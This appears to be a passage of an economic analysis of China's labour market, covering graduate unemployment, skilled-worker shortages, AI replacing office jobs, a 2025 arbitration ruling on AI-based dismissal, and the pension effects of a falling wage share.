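China's immediate problem seems to be a labour surplus, with high youth unemployment and too few research posts for people with doctorates. Automation could make this worse in the 2020s, before the workforce starts to shrink quickly.

Labor shortages and unemployment can exist together because they involve different groups of workers. In 2016 the government forecast that ten manufacturing industries would lack nearly 30 million skilled workers by 2025. Few graduates want those jobs, which often have long hours and low status. AI takes over the office work that graduates trained for, so it could leave China with more unemployed graduates and still too few electricians and nurses.

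Officials are trying to limit job losses from AI. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, arbitrators decided that replacing an employee with AI was not a lawful reason for dismissal. Such rulings protect existing employees but may make firms more reluctant to hire beginners. They also slow the adoption of AI, which other policies promote.

The gains from automation may also be hard to use for pensions. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that in the industries easiest to automate, ageing raised productivity but reduced the share of income going to workers. China funds urban pensions mainly from contributions on wages. If wages fell from 50 to 45 percent of GDP, contributions at the same rates would fall by a tenth relative to GDP, even if robots had made the country richer. The government would then have to tax profits or consumption more to support the old, and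 companies fund most of their research from profits.
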